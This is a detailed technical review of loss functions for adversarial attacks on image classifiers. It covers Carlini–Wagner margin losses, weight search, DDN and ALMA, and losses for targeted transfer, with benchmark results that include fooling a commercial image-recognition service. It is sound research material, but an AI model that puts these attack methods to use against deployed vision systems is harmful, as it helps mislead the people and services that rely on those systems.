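| f4 | Target probability | max(0.5 − p, 0) | 0.46 |
| f5 | Log of target probability | −log(2p − 2) | undefined |
| f6 | Logit gap | max(z* − z, 0) | 3.00 |
| f7 | Logit gap | softplus(z* − z) − log 2 | 2.36 |

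Two of the formulas cannot be right as printed. The negative value of f1 would mean that the attack has already succeeded, although the network gives "fox" a probability of only 4%. The sign of f1 is reversed, so minimizing it would lower the fox probability further. Correcting the sign gives J − 1, which can still indicate success too early, because it is zero or negative whenever p is at least 0.37, and another class could still have a probability of 0.6. The formula for f5 takes the logarithm of 2p − 2, which is undefined because p never exceeds 1 and 2p − 2 is therefore never positive. The natural fix is −log(2p), which reaches zero at p = 0.5.

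f4 has a milder fault. A class can win with a probability of 0.4 if the rest is spread over many others, so f4 sometimes demands more than the condition does. The other four pass, ties aside, since softplus(u) − log 2 is zero or negative exactly when u is. Oddly, a test for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, *find bug in paper*, asks which of the seven formulas are wrong and has f3 and f7 in its answer key along with f1, f4 and f5. The algebra clears both.

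Carlini and Wagner ran every loss on 1,000 random instances from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured distortion by the L2 norm. They tried three ways of keeping pixel values in range. When they clipped the image after each step and targeted the hardest wrong label, f6 always succeeded, with a mean distortion of 5.89. f5 and f1 also always succeeded, but with mean distortions of 6.12 and 7.37. f7 did about as well as f6 throughout the comparison.

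The losses built on raw probabilities did much worse. f2 succeeded on 53% of instances with a mean distortion of 18.90, and f3 on 59% with a mean of 24.01. f4 succeeded on only 35%. Its mean distortion of 4.10 was the lowest of all, but the mean covers only successful attacks, which were probably the easy cases. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but by these figures that is true only among the losses that always succeeded.

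The difference between the results for f1 and f5 is puzzling. After the repairs above, the two functions differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient and should produce much the same images. The code that produced the results probably used a different formula for at least one of them. The comparison therefore supports the advantage of logit gaps over probability gaps more firmly than the exact ranking of cross-entropy.

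For their main attack, Carlini and Wagner chose f6 and added a confidence margin κ:

f(x′) = max( z* − z, −κ )

With κ = 0, this margin loss stops decreasing once the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. A larger κ requires the target's logit to exceed that value by κ, which matters for transfer. The untargeted version uses the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the others, which is 3 − 1 = 2 for the cat photograph.

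In one comparison on ImageNet with randomly chosen target labels, the new L2 attack succeeded on every image with a mean distortion of 0.37. The researchers' own implementation of the 2013 attack succeeded on 82% of images with a mean distortion of 0.80. This difference cannot be attributed to the loss alone, because the new attack also used a different optimizer and started from several random points. It kept pixel values in range by expressing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimizing w, which can take any value.

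When Carlini and Wagner used the L-infinity norm as the distortion penalty, gradient descent got stuck. That norm penalizes only the largest change, so while the attack reduces the change to one pixel, the change to another can grow unchecked, and on the next step the roles reverse. They replaced the norm with the sum of the amounts by which pixel changes exceeded a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

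### What the hinge does to the weight

The margin loss is flat beyond a point called the hinge. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters for c. The cat photograph starts with an untargeted gap of 2. Suppose moving a distance s in some direction changes the gap to 2 − 4s and adds s² to the distortion penalty. The label flips at s = 0.5, so that is the ideal distance.

With the hinge, the attack minimizes

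s² + c · max(2 − 4s, 0)

While the gap is open, the loss pushes outward with strength 4c and the penalty pulls back with strength 2s, so they balance at s = 2c. If c is below 0.25, this point is below 0.5 and the attack fails. If c is 0.25 or more, the attack reaches s = 0.5, where the loss goes flat and stops pushing the image further.

Without the hinge, the objective is s² + c(2 − 4s), which is minimized at s = 2c for every c. With a weight of 1, the minimum is at s = 2, four times as far as necessary to flip the label. Cross-entropy falls between the hinged and unhinged losses. With two classes, cross-entropy for the wrong label equals softplus of the gap, whose gradient shrinks gradually after the label flips but never reaches zero.

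| c | s with hinged gap | s with unhinged gap | s with two-class cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 (fails) | 0.20 (fails) | 0.16 (fails) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 20.00 | 1.19 |

How much the weight c matters depends on the shape of the loss. With a hinge loss, c only has to be large enough. If the loss has no hinge, setting c too high increases the distortion by an amount that depends on how quickly the loss flattens.

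Carlini and Wagner plotted how often their attack with f6 succeeded on MNIST, and at what distance, for values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below about 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always did, but the distance grew with c, even though f6 has a hinge. The one-dimensional example doesn't show this effect because it has only one direction to move in. In an image, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, with little weight on distance, so the attack can cross the decision boundary farther from the original than necessary. The best weight is therefore usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds.

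### Finding the weight by binary search

An attacker can find that weight, c, by trial. A common search starts by running the whole attack with a small c, such as 0.01. If a run fails, its c becomes the lower bound and the next run uses ten times that value. The first c that succeeds becomes the upper bound. Each later run uses the midpoint between the bounds, which replaces the upper bound if the run succeeds and the lower bound if it fails. The attacker keeps the adversarial image closest to the original from all the runs.

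In the worked example, where the threshold is 0.25, nine runs would use these weights:

0.01 (fails), 0.1 (fails), 1 (succeeds), 0.55 (succeeds), 0.325 (succeeds), 0.2125 (fails), 0.269 (succeeds), 0.241 (fails), 0.255 (succeeds)

The search is essential with the unhinged loss, where it lowers s from 2 on the third run to 0.51 on the ninth. With the hinged loss, s is already 0.5 on the third run, and the remaining six runs do not lower it further. On a real image, those six runs can still help, because a smaller c makes the early steps less greedy.

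The procedure requires a lot of computation. In the comparison of the seven losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps in each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. An attacker cannot easily skip the search by reusing a weight that worked before, because the best weight depends on the image. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST with nine rounds, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher weights than ordinary ones.

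### Losses whose gradient changes scale

For some losses, the best weight changes even during the attack on a single image. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost flat at the original image and steep near the decision boundary. A loss built directly on the probability, such as f4, therefore has a small gradient at the original image and a large one near the boundary.

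Suppose a two-class network starts with a gap of 14 logits, which shrinks as 14 − 28s, so the label again flips at s = 0.5. The slope of f4 is about 0.00002 at the start and 7 at the boundary. With the penalty s², a weight c below about 1,100 leaves the attack stuck close to the original image, because the penalty's gradient soon cancels the small gradient of the loss. At the boundary, a weight of 0.14 would be enough to balance the penalty. An attack that keeps c at 1,100 therefore arrives there with a weighted loss gradient almost 8,000 times as large as the penalty's, and ordinary gradient steps will overshoot. No single c suits both ends of the path with f4, whereas the margin loss has a constant slope of 28, so any c above 0.036 works throughout.

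This agrees with the experiments, where the average weight for f4 was about a million. Carlini and Wagner offer the same explanation for the cross-entropy loss f1, with an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. That doesn't fit the usual definition of cross-entropy for a target label. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability, so it is close to −1 when the target is very improbable and weakens to −0.5 when p reaches one half.

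The explanation does fit untargeted attacks, which raise the cross-entropy of the true class. As Rony and colleagues note, trained networks often give the correct class a probability very close to 1, so this loss starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack, and the size of its gradient changes too. For targeted attacks, a better explanation seems to be that cross-entropy has no hinge. Carlini and Wagner observe that gradient descent can keep lowering it by moving much farther from the original image, which produces confident but distant examples. The search over c limits this extra distortion, which may be why the distortion with f1 was only 25% higher than with f6.

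### Attacks that drop the fixed weight

If the trouble comes from balancing two terms with one constant, an attack can avoid adding them up at all. Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) does this for the L2 norm. It keeps a current distance ε from the original image, initially 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
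2. Reduce ε by 5% if the current image is adversarial, and increase it by 5% if it is not.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

After the last step, the attack returns the adversarial image it found that is closest to the original. The loss determines only the direction of the change, while the distance from the original depends on whether the current image is adversarial. Every gradient is rescaled to the same length, so changes in the scale of cross-entropy during the attack no longer matter.

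DDN needs far less computation than the Carlini–Wagner attack. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine rounds of search took more than 35 hours and averaged 21,309 gradient computations, with a mean L2 distortion of 0.469. DDN with 100 gradients took under ten minutes and had a mean distortion of 0.383, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. With 300 gradients, it succeeded on every image. On MNIST, DDN's distortion with 100 gradients was about 4% higher than Carlini–Wagner's with 54,007.

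In the same experiments, Rony and colleagues also ran the penalized Carlini–Wagner attack for 100 steps with one fixed c instead of a search, after tuning c and the step size for each dataset. For the hardest target class of each MNIST digit, the attack succeeded on 31.7% of images. DDN succeeded on all of them with the same number of steps and with settings shared across datasets.

DDN gives up generality in return. Rescaling a perturbation to a given length is trivial under the L2 norm, but many measures of visible difference have no such shortcut. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, therefore kept the two-term objective and let the weight adjust itself. Their attack, ALMA, minimizes

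D(x + δ, x) + P(h, ρ, μ)

where h is a rescaled logit gap that turns negative when the attack succeeds. P is a penalty on h, and μ is a multiplier that takes over the role of c. After each step, ALMA computes a new multiplier from the slope of P:

μ̂ = μ + 2μρh + ½ρ²h² if h ≥ 0, and μ̂ = μ / (1 − ρh)² if h < 0

With μ and ρ both equal to 1, an image that is not yet adversarial, with h = 0.5, gives μ̂ = 2.13, and one that is already adversarial, with h = −0.5, gives 0.44. The weight rises while the attack is failing and falls once it has succeeded. The second parameter, ρ, sets how sharply μ changes. ALMA increases ρ by 20% at intervals if the attack has found no adversarial example and has stopped making progress.

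A plain penalty method may have to increase its weight without limit to enforce a constraint. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a related augmented Lagrangian to find a single perturbation that works on many images. The paper explains that the multipliers remove the need for an unlimited increase in weight, and that the squared penalty terms guide the search while the multiplier estimates are still poor.

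The textbook method solves a full minimization before each update of μ, which proved too slow for adversarial attacks. Updating μ at every step is faster but makes it fluctuate, so ALMA averages each new value with the earlier ones. On one MNIST digit, this averaging reduced the final distortion from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA's main advantage is that it works with distortion measures other than norms. With CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference, it reached a median of 0.63 on ImageNet using 1,000 gradients, while a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same measure reached 1.39 using about 5,600. But the self-adjusting weight needs many steps to settle. On MNIST, ALMA and DDN both had a median L2 distortion of 1.61 with 1,000 steps, but with 100 steps the median was 2.38 for ALMA and 1.86 for DDN. The attacker must also choose the length of the first step, which requires a rough estimate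 of the final distortion. A thorough search over fixed values of c can still find closer examples than ALMA. The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack did so on CIFAR-10 under LPIPS, a measure of difference based on a network's features, but it took more than six times the computation.

Cinà and colleagues later compared such attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately. They scored each attack by how close its perturbations came in size to the smallest that any attack had found. DDN ranked first for the L2 norm on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nearly all the top attacks normalized or projected the gradient, which makes the step size independent of the scale of the loss. The limit put the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because its usual settings call for several runs of 10,000 steps to find c.

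A fixed-budget attack can do equally well at finding small perturbations if the attacker searches over ε instead of c. When Cinà and colleagues did this with APGD, an iterative attack that adapts its step size, it tied with DDN at 92.9% for the L2 norm on CIFAR-10. Such an attack has no penalty weight to tune, but it still needs a good loss. On ImageNet under the L2 norm, an APGD implementation that used a rescaled logit gap by default scored 95.9%, while one that used cross-entropy scored 36.2%, although other differences in the code may have contributed.

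## Losses on the output scores of a surrogate network

In targeted attacks, the choice of loss can more than double the transfer rate. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16. VGG-16 gave the target label to 30.4% of the images when the attack minimized cross-entropy, and to 62.7% when it raised the target class's logit. Both attacks used the same perturbation limit, number of steps and image transformations.

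The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks during the attack, but most of these attacks discard its magnitude. The usual explanation, that the gradient vanishes, therefore can't be right as it stands.

### The shrinking gradient

Write t for the class the attacker has chosen. Targeted cross-entropy is

J = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term contributes −1 for the target and the second contributes each class's softmax probability, which gives the derivatives met earlier:

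∂J/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1, and ∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other class

The logit loss used by Zhao and colleagues is −zₜ. Its derivative is −1 with respect to the target logit and 0 with respect to every other logit throughout the attack.

| Target probability pₜ | Lead over a single competitor, in logits | Cross-entropy: target | Cross-entropy: all other classes together | Logit loss: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
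| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | −0.0001 | +0.0001 | −1 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks fifty-fold as the target probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes the attack hard to improve even with more steps, whereas the constant gradient of the logit loss lets it keep improving. *S⁴ST* (2024), which proposes an attack based on rescaling the image, gives the same explanation and calls the logit loss a direct solution.

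### What the sign function leaves over

Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number does not change the steps taken by I-FGSM, which uses only its sign, or MI-FGSM, which first divides each gradient by its L1 norm.

The cross-entropy gradient can be split into such a number and a direction. Let qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pₜ) be class i's share of the probability that the target class does not yet have. The derivatives above are then (1 − pₜ) times −1 for the target and (1 − pₜ) times qᵢ for each other class. Without the factor (1 − pₜ), they are exactly the derivatives of

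−log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ) = −zₜ + log Σᵢ≠ₜ exp(zᵢ)

This function is minus the log-odds of the target class. Its gradient with respect to the logits never vanishes, because the derivative for the target's logit is always −1. The other derivatives always add up to 1. In exact arithmetic, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each take the same steps with cross-entropy as with this function, so the difference between cross-entropy and the logit loss must come from something other than the gradient's overall size.

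Numerical precision is one possible explanation. In the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so pₜ rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes' total probability drops below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With one competing class, that requires a lead of about 17 logits. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead levels off at around 10 on ResNet-50. Rounding could matter for a few extreme images or in lower-precision arithmetic, but it hardly accounts for a difference of 30 percentage points.

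Small gradients also matter when an attack uses momentum. If the attack adds up raw gradients without dividing them by their norms, a gradient computed at pₜ = 0.99 counts for about a fiftieth of one computed at 0.5, and the early steps determine the direction of the late ones. Standard MI-FGSM avoids this by dividing each gradient by its norm. When its decay factor μ is 1, it has a milder version of the problem with any loss, because the running total never discounts old gradients and each new one makes up a smaller part of it.

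This leaves the balance between classes. In most classifiers the last layer computes each logit as zᵢ = wᵢ · φ + bᵢ, where φ is the vector of features and wᵢ the weights of class i. An attack using cross-entropy moves the features in the direction

wₜ − Σᵢ≠ₜ qᵢ wᵢ

whereas with the logit loss the direction is simply wₜ. Once the target class leads, most of the remaining probability usually belongs to a few similar classes. Suppose the attacker wants "fox", the only serious competitor is "dog", and the last layer has one feature for a canine shape and one for a bushy tail. If the fox weights are (2, 1) and the dog weights (2, −1), cross-entropy gives the direction (0, 2), which adds no canine shape at all. The logit loss gives (2, 1).

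A second network probably needs evidence of a canine shape before it classifies an image as a fox, and it may not separate foxes from dogs by the same details as the surrogate. If so, cross-entropy transfers badly because it uses the perturbation budget to separate the target class from its nearest rivals on one particular network. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, but several experiments fit it better than they fit a vanishing gradient. Zhao and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner margin loss transfers consistently worse than the logit loss. The margin loss has a constant gradient until its hinge, so a shrinking gradient can't explain its worse transfer before that point, but it does put all of the opposing weight on one competing class.

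### Poincaré distance and the triplet loss

The concern about shrinking gradients goes back to 2020, when Li, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry. In the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, distances grow without limit towards the surface. The distance between two points u and v is

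d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

The attack sets u to the logits divided by their L1 norm, and v to the one-hot vector for the target class minus a constant of 0.0001, which keeps v just inside the ball. The gradient should be steep near the ball's surface, so it was meant to grow as the attack approached its target.

Li and colleagues used the Poincaré distance as a loss to address a problem they named noise curing. Over 20 steps of a targeted MI-FGSM attack with cross-entropy, successive perturbations became nearly identical. They attributed this to momentum, which lets early gradients dominate so that the attack can no longer adjust its direction near the target class. With the Poincaré distance, successive perturbations were less alike, and the gradient grew mildly over the attack. These measurements were averaged over only ten images. The published algorithm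 also adds gradients to the running total without MI-FGSM's usual division by the L1 norm. That gives late gradients more weight when they are large, so the new loss and the altered momentum may both have contributed to the result.

With 1,000 classes, the geometry probably contributes little. If the logits average 2 in absolute value, their L1 norm is 2,000, and even a target logit of 40 becomes an entry of only 0.02 in u. So u stays near the centre of the ball, far from the region where distances grow very rapidly. Near the centre, the loss is roughly a constant minus twice the target's entry in u, so minimizing it mostly raises the target's logit relative to the total size of all the logits. This makes it similar to the logit loss, and is consistent with the gradient having grown only mildly.

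The second part of the proposal is a triplet loss, which also uses the true class:

[ D(l, yₜ) − D(l, y_true) + γ ]₊, with D(l, y) = 1 − |l · y| / (‖l‖₂ ‖y‖₂)

Here l is the logit vector, yₜ and y_true are one-hot vectors for the target and true classes, and the brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero. The loss falls when the logits point more towards the target class than towards the true one. Li and colleagues noticed that the target network still classified more images correctly when the Poincaré distance was used alone, and the triplet term reduced their number. They gave this term a weight of 0.01 and a margin γ of 0.007.

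The main experiment attacked five ImageNet networks at once and tested the result on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. After 20 steps, cross-entropy with random resizing and padding reached an average success rate of 29.1% on the held-out network. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and the triplet loss to 38.0%. Against networks trained on adversarial examples, the full loss raised the rate from 0.7% to 1.2% in one case, and from 13.7% to 18.1% when the attack also smoothed its gradients.

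The cross-entropy attack in this experiment succeeded on only 81.2% of images, even against the five networks used to compute it. Twenty steps were evidently too few for the attack to finish, and this was Zhao and colleagues' main criticism.

### The logit loss and 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues ran the three losses for up to 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 2, both in 8-bit levels. All three attacks used momentum, gradient smoothing, and random resizing and padding (DI). DI alone made targeted attacks transfer substantially, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone changed little. The table gives the targeted transfer rate in percent after 20, 100 and 300 steps. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network whose layers each receive the outputs of many earlier layers.

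| Surrogate and target | Cross-entropy | Poincaré + triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
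| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2 |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 2.0 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9 |

After 20 steps, the losses perform similarly on most pairs, so a study that stopped there would miss most of the difference between them. In an ensemble test like the one from 2020, Poincaré with triplet loss was ahead of cross-entropy after 20 steps, 56.8% to 51.6%, but after 100 steps cross-entropy was ahead, 87.7% to 84.4%.

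Other papers have closely reproduced the cross-entropy baseline. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Weng and colleagues measured 42.7% and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) measured 44.9%, compared with the original 42.6%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the Poincaré loss's poor performance to its growing gradient, which they think makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. This explanation has the same problem as the one based on the vanishing gradient, because with sign updates every step has length α regardless of the gradient's size.

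The choice of target label matters too. When the target was the network's second-ranked class for the original image, cross-entropy did best, with 89.9% against 83.8% for the logit loss. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy fell to 25.1% and the logit loss only to 52.8%. The way each loss balances the classes may explain this difference. If the target already ranks second, the true class is the main obstacle on any network, so lowering its score helps on all of them. A low-ranked target first needs features of its own, which the logit loss supplies.

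Attacks computed on four networks together made Google's commercial image-recognition service return the chosen label for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss, 8 with the Poincaré loss and 7 with cross-entropy. When the goal was only to remove the correct label, the logit loss and cross-entropy each succeeded on 51 images.

The simple logit loss also compared well with far more resource-intensive methods. One of these, TTP, trains an image generator for each target label on a large set of extra photographs. In a test with ten target labels, TTP reached 78.6% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 at a budget of 16, and the logit loss reached 72.5%. At a budget of 8, the rates were 46.7% and 46.8%. When both methods used four ResNets, the logit loss did better at both budgets, reaching 97.7% at 16 compared with 89.6% for TTP.

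### Temperature and other logit calibrations

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits during an attack, using 50 images on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its closest competitors all rose in the first few steps. The target's lead then levelled off, and the logits fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its lead kept growing, and the competitors' logits also rose considerably. The rise in the competitors' logits fits the fox example, in which raising the fox logit adds canine features and so raises the dog logit too.

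The levelling-off is harder to explain. A sign attack using cross-entropy in effect maximizes the log-odds of the target class, so the target's lead should keep growing until the budget runs out. The strongest competing class may change from step to step, particularly when the attack resizes the image at random, so that successive steps partly cancel. Measuring how often the strongest competitor changes would test this.

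Weng and colleagues' remedy was to keep cross-entropy but shrink the logits first. The simplest version divides them all by a constant temperature T. The competitors' shares then become

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(zⱼ/T)

A competitor that trails the strongest one by 5 logits gets 0.7% of the strongest one's weight at T = 1 and 37% at T = 5. The temperature also changes the size of the gradient, but sign updates ignore size. Varying T therefore nearly isolates the effect of the balance between classes. The table shows targeted transfer rates after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

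| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 | 29.1 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 50 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 14.5 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 62.4 | 13.9 |

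The rates at high temperature approach those of the logit loss because, as T grows, every competitor gets the same share and the direction becomes wₜ minus the average of the other classes' weights. In trained ImageNet networks, the weights of all classes add up to nearly zero, so this direction is close to wₜ. Weng and colleagues give this argument, and they also point out that I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which weakens their own account of the vanishing gradient.

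With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best temperature is 5 or 10, not the highest, so some pressure on the labels that compete most strongly with the target label evidently helps. One reason, offered in *Enhancing targeted transferability via suppressing high-confidence labels* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is that labels with high confidence in the surrogate tend to have high confidence in the target network too. Suppressing them therefore removes labels that would probably also compete in the target network. The paper's attack also adds an untargeted loss to push the image away from its original label. On VGG-16, the best temperature is much higher, so an attacker can't use the same value for every network.

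To avoid choosing T, the second calibration divides the logits by the gap between the two highest ones. The temperature then rises as the attack gains ground: a lead of 2 gives T = 2 and a lead of 10 gives T = 10. The target's calibrated probability can never exceed 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Around the moment the label flips, though, the gap is close to zero and nearly all the weight falls on one competitor. The third calibration drops the softmax and maximizes the cosine between the features and the target class's weights:

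L = −wₜ · φ / (‖wₜ‖ ‖φ‖)

In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the gap-based version reached 76.5% and the cosine version 77.2%. Combining the cosine loss with T = 5 gave 82.4%, the best result in the study for that pair. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the cosine loss reached only 0.5% on DenseNet-121, and Weng and colleagues do not explain this failure.

The calibrated losses did not always perform best. For the lowest-ranked target class, the gap-based version had a success rate of 23.0%, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 66.3% for the cosine loss. On Google's service, the logit loss produced the chosen label for 16 of 100 images, the loss with T = 5 for 15, and the gap-based version for 12.

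Other researchers have continued to adjust the balance. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) proposes a balanced logit loss with an adaptive optimization scheme, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) combines a new calibration with feature mixing.

### Where the size of the gradient does count

Sign updates remove a factor common to the whole gradient, but they don't remove differences in size between terms that the attacker has added together. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced the attack SU, which adds to the loss the cosine similarity between the features of the full image and those of a random crop. The paper reports that this term helps much less alongside the logit loss than alongside cross-entropy, and attributes this to the logit loss being unbounded while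 cosine similarity is bounded. The derivatives explain the result more directly. As the target probability approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks toward zero, and the cosine term then largely determines the update direction. The gradient of the logit loss doesn't shrink in this way, so it continues to affect the direction throughout the attack.

Gradient shrinkage also matters when an attacker trains a generator by ordinary gradient descent, since the updates then usually depend on the gradient's size. Weng and colleagues trained TTP's generator on ImageNet images with three losses, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The average over five networks, including ResNet-50, was 80.2% with plain cross-entropy, 83.1% with TTP's own loss and 92.0% with cross-entropy at T = 5. Vanishing gradients may well explain this result, but the change in the gradient's direction could equally be the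 cause.

### Relative cross-entropy

In 2022 Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, reached nearly the same loss from another starting point. They were mainly interested in untargeted attacks and wanted the true class to end up far down the network's ranking, not just in second place. For K classes, their relative cross-entropy subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes:

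RCE(y) = J(x, y) − (1/K) Σₖ J(x, k)

The softmax terms cancel, leaving −z_y plus the average logit. The gradient with respect to the logits is 1/K − 1 for class y and 1/K for every other class, and it doesn't depend on where the image currently lies.

For the cat photograph, with logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, an untargeted attack pushes the cat logit down and one or both of the others up, and the losses divide the upward push differently. Cross-entropy puts 73% of it on "dog", the nearest wrong class, and the margin loss puts all of it there. Relative cross-entropy splits it equally between "dog" and "fox", so the image moves directly away from "cat" rather than towards the nearest boundary.

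Zhang and colleagues also found that a network's logits almost always add up to nearly zero, so the average logit is close to zero and relative cross-entropy for a target class becomes −zₜ, the logit loss. The two losses also gave similar results in experiments. Using the same three techniques as Zhao and colleagues, targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with relative cross-entropy reached 70.2% on DenseNet-121, 59.8% on VGG-16 and 9.3% on Inception-v3 after 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues reported 72.5%, 62.7% and 9.4% for the logit loss after 300 steps. The logit loss, high-temperature cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy produce practically the same attack.

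In untargeted attacks, relative cross-entropy pushed the true class much further down the ranking than cross-entropy did, but raised the success rate only slightly. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, cross-entropy left the true class at an average rank of 753 out of 1,000, and relative cross-entropy put it last on every image. When the attacks were transferred to VGG-16, the average rank was 214 with cross-entropy and 431 with relative cross-entropy, but the success rates were 98.4% and 98.5%. Without the techniques that aid transfer, the rates were 76.4% and 78.5%. In the 2026 benchmark, an untargeted attack called Fuzziness-tuned, which rescales the logits with a temperature, fooled VGG-16 on 57.3% of images, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM with plain cross-entropy.

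### Whether more steps help

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues argued against the belief that a stronger attack on the surrogate transfers worse. This belief is based largely on comparing I-FGSM with single-step FGSM.

The comparison changes both the number and the size of the steps, because the usual step size is α = ε/T, where T is now the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues varied the two separately. Taking more steps of a fixed size improved transfer until it levelled off, and increasing the step size while keeping the number of steps fixed also improved it. Given enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM.

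Transfer rose with the L2 norm of the perturbation, which supports the suspicion that I-FGSM transfers worse partly because it makes smaller changes. Zhang and colleagues note that the norm can't be the only factor, since I-FGSM could then never beat FGSM, which changes nearly every value by the maximum. Their I-FGSM, with 20 steps of 4 levels, fooled VGG-16 on 76.4% of images, while the benchmark's version, with 10 steps of 1.6, fooled it on 36.5%. The two studies used different copies of the networks, so the step size may not account for the whole gap.

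In targeted attacks, the benefit of more steps depends on the loss. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, going from 20 to 300 steps raised the success rate of transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 by 39 percentage points with the logit loss, but by only 13 with cross-entropy. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy gained nothing. Extra steps improve transfer when they follow a direction that other networks share, but do little when the direction is peculiar to the surrogate. Overfitting to the surrogate is therefore a risk, but the number of steps is a poor measure of it.

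Whether stronger attacks transfer better depends on how strength is measured. Zhang and colleagues measured it by how far the true class falls in the ranking of classes. Strength measured this way carries over from one network to another, unlike the success rate on the surrogate.

### The losses in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested three of these losses on 300-step targeted attacks from ResNet-50. The last row is the average over the twelve columns other than ResNet-50, seven for ordinary networks and five for defenses.

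| Tested on | Poincaré + triplet | Logit | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 100.0 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| VGG-16 | 5.0 | 22.8 | 21.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 7.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.7 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| ViT | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| PiT | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Visformer | 13.9 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Swin | 5.0 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Mean without ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 11.0 |

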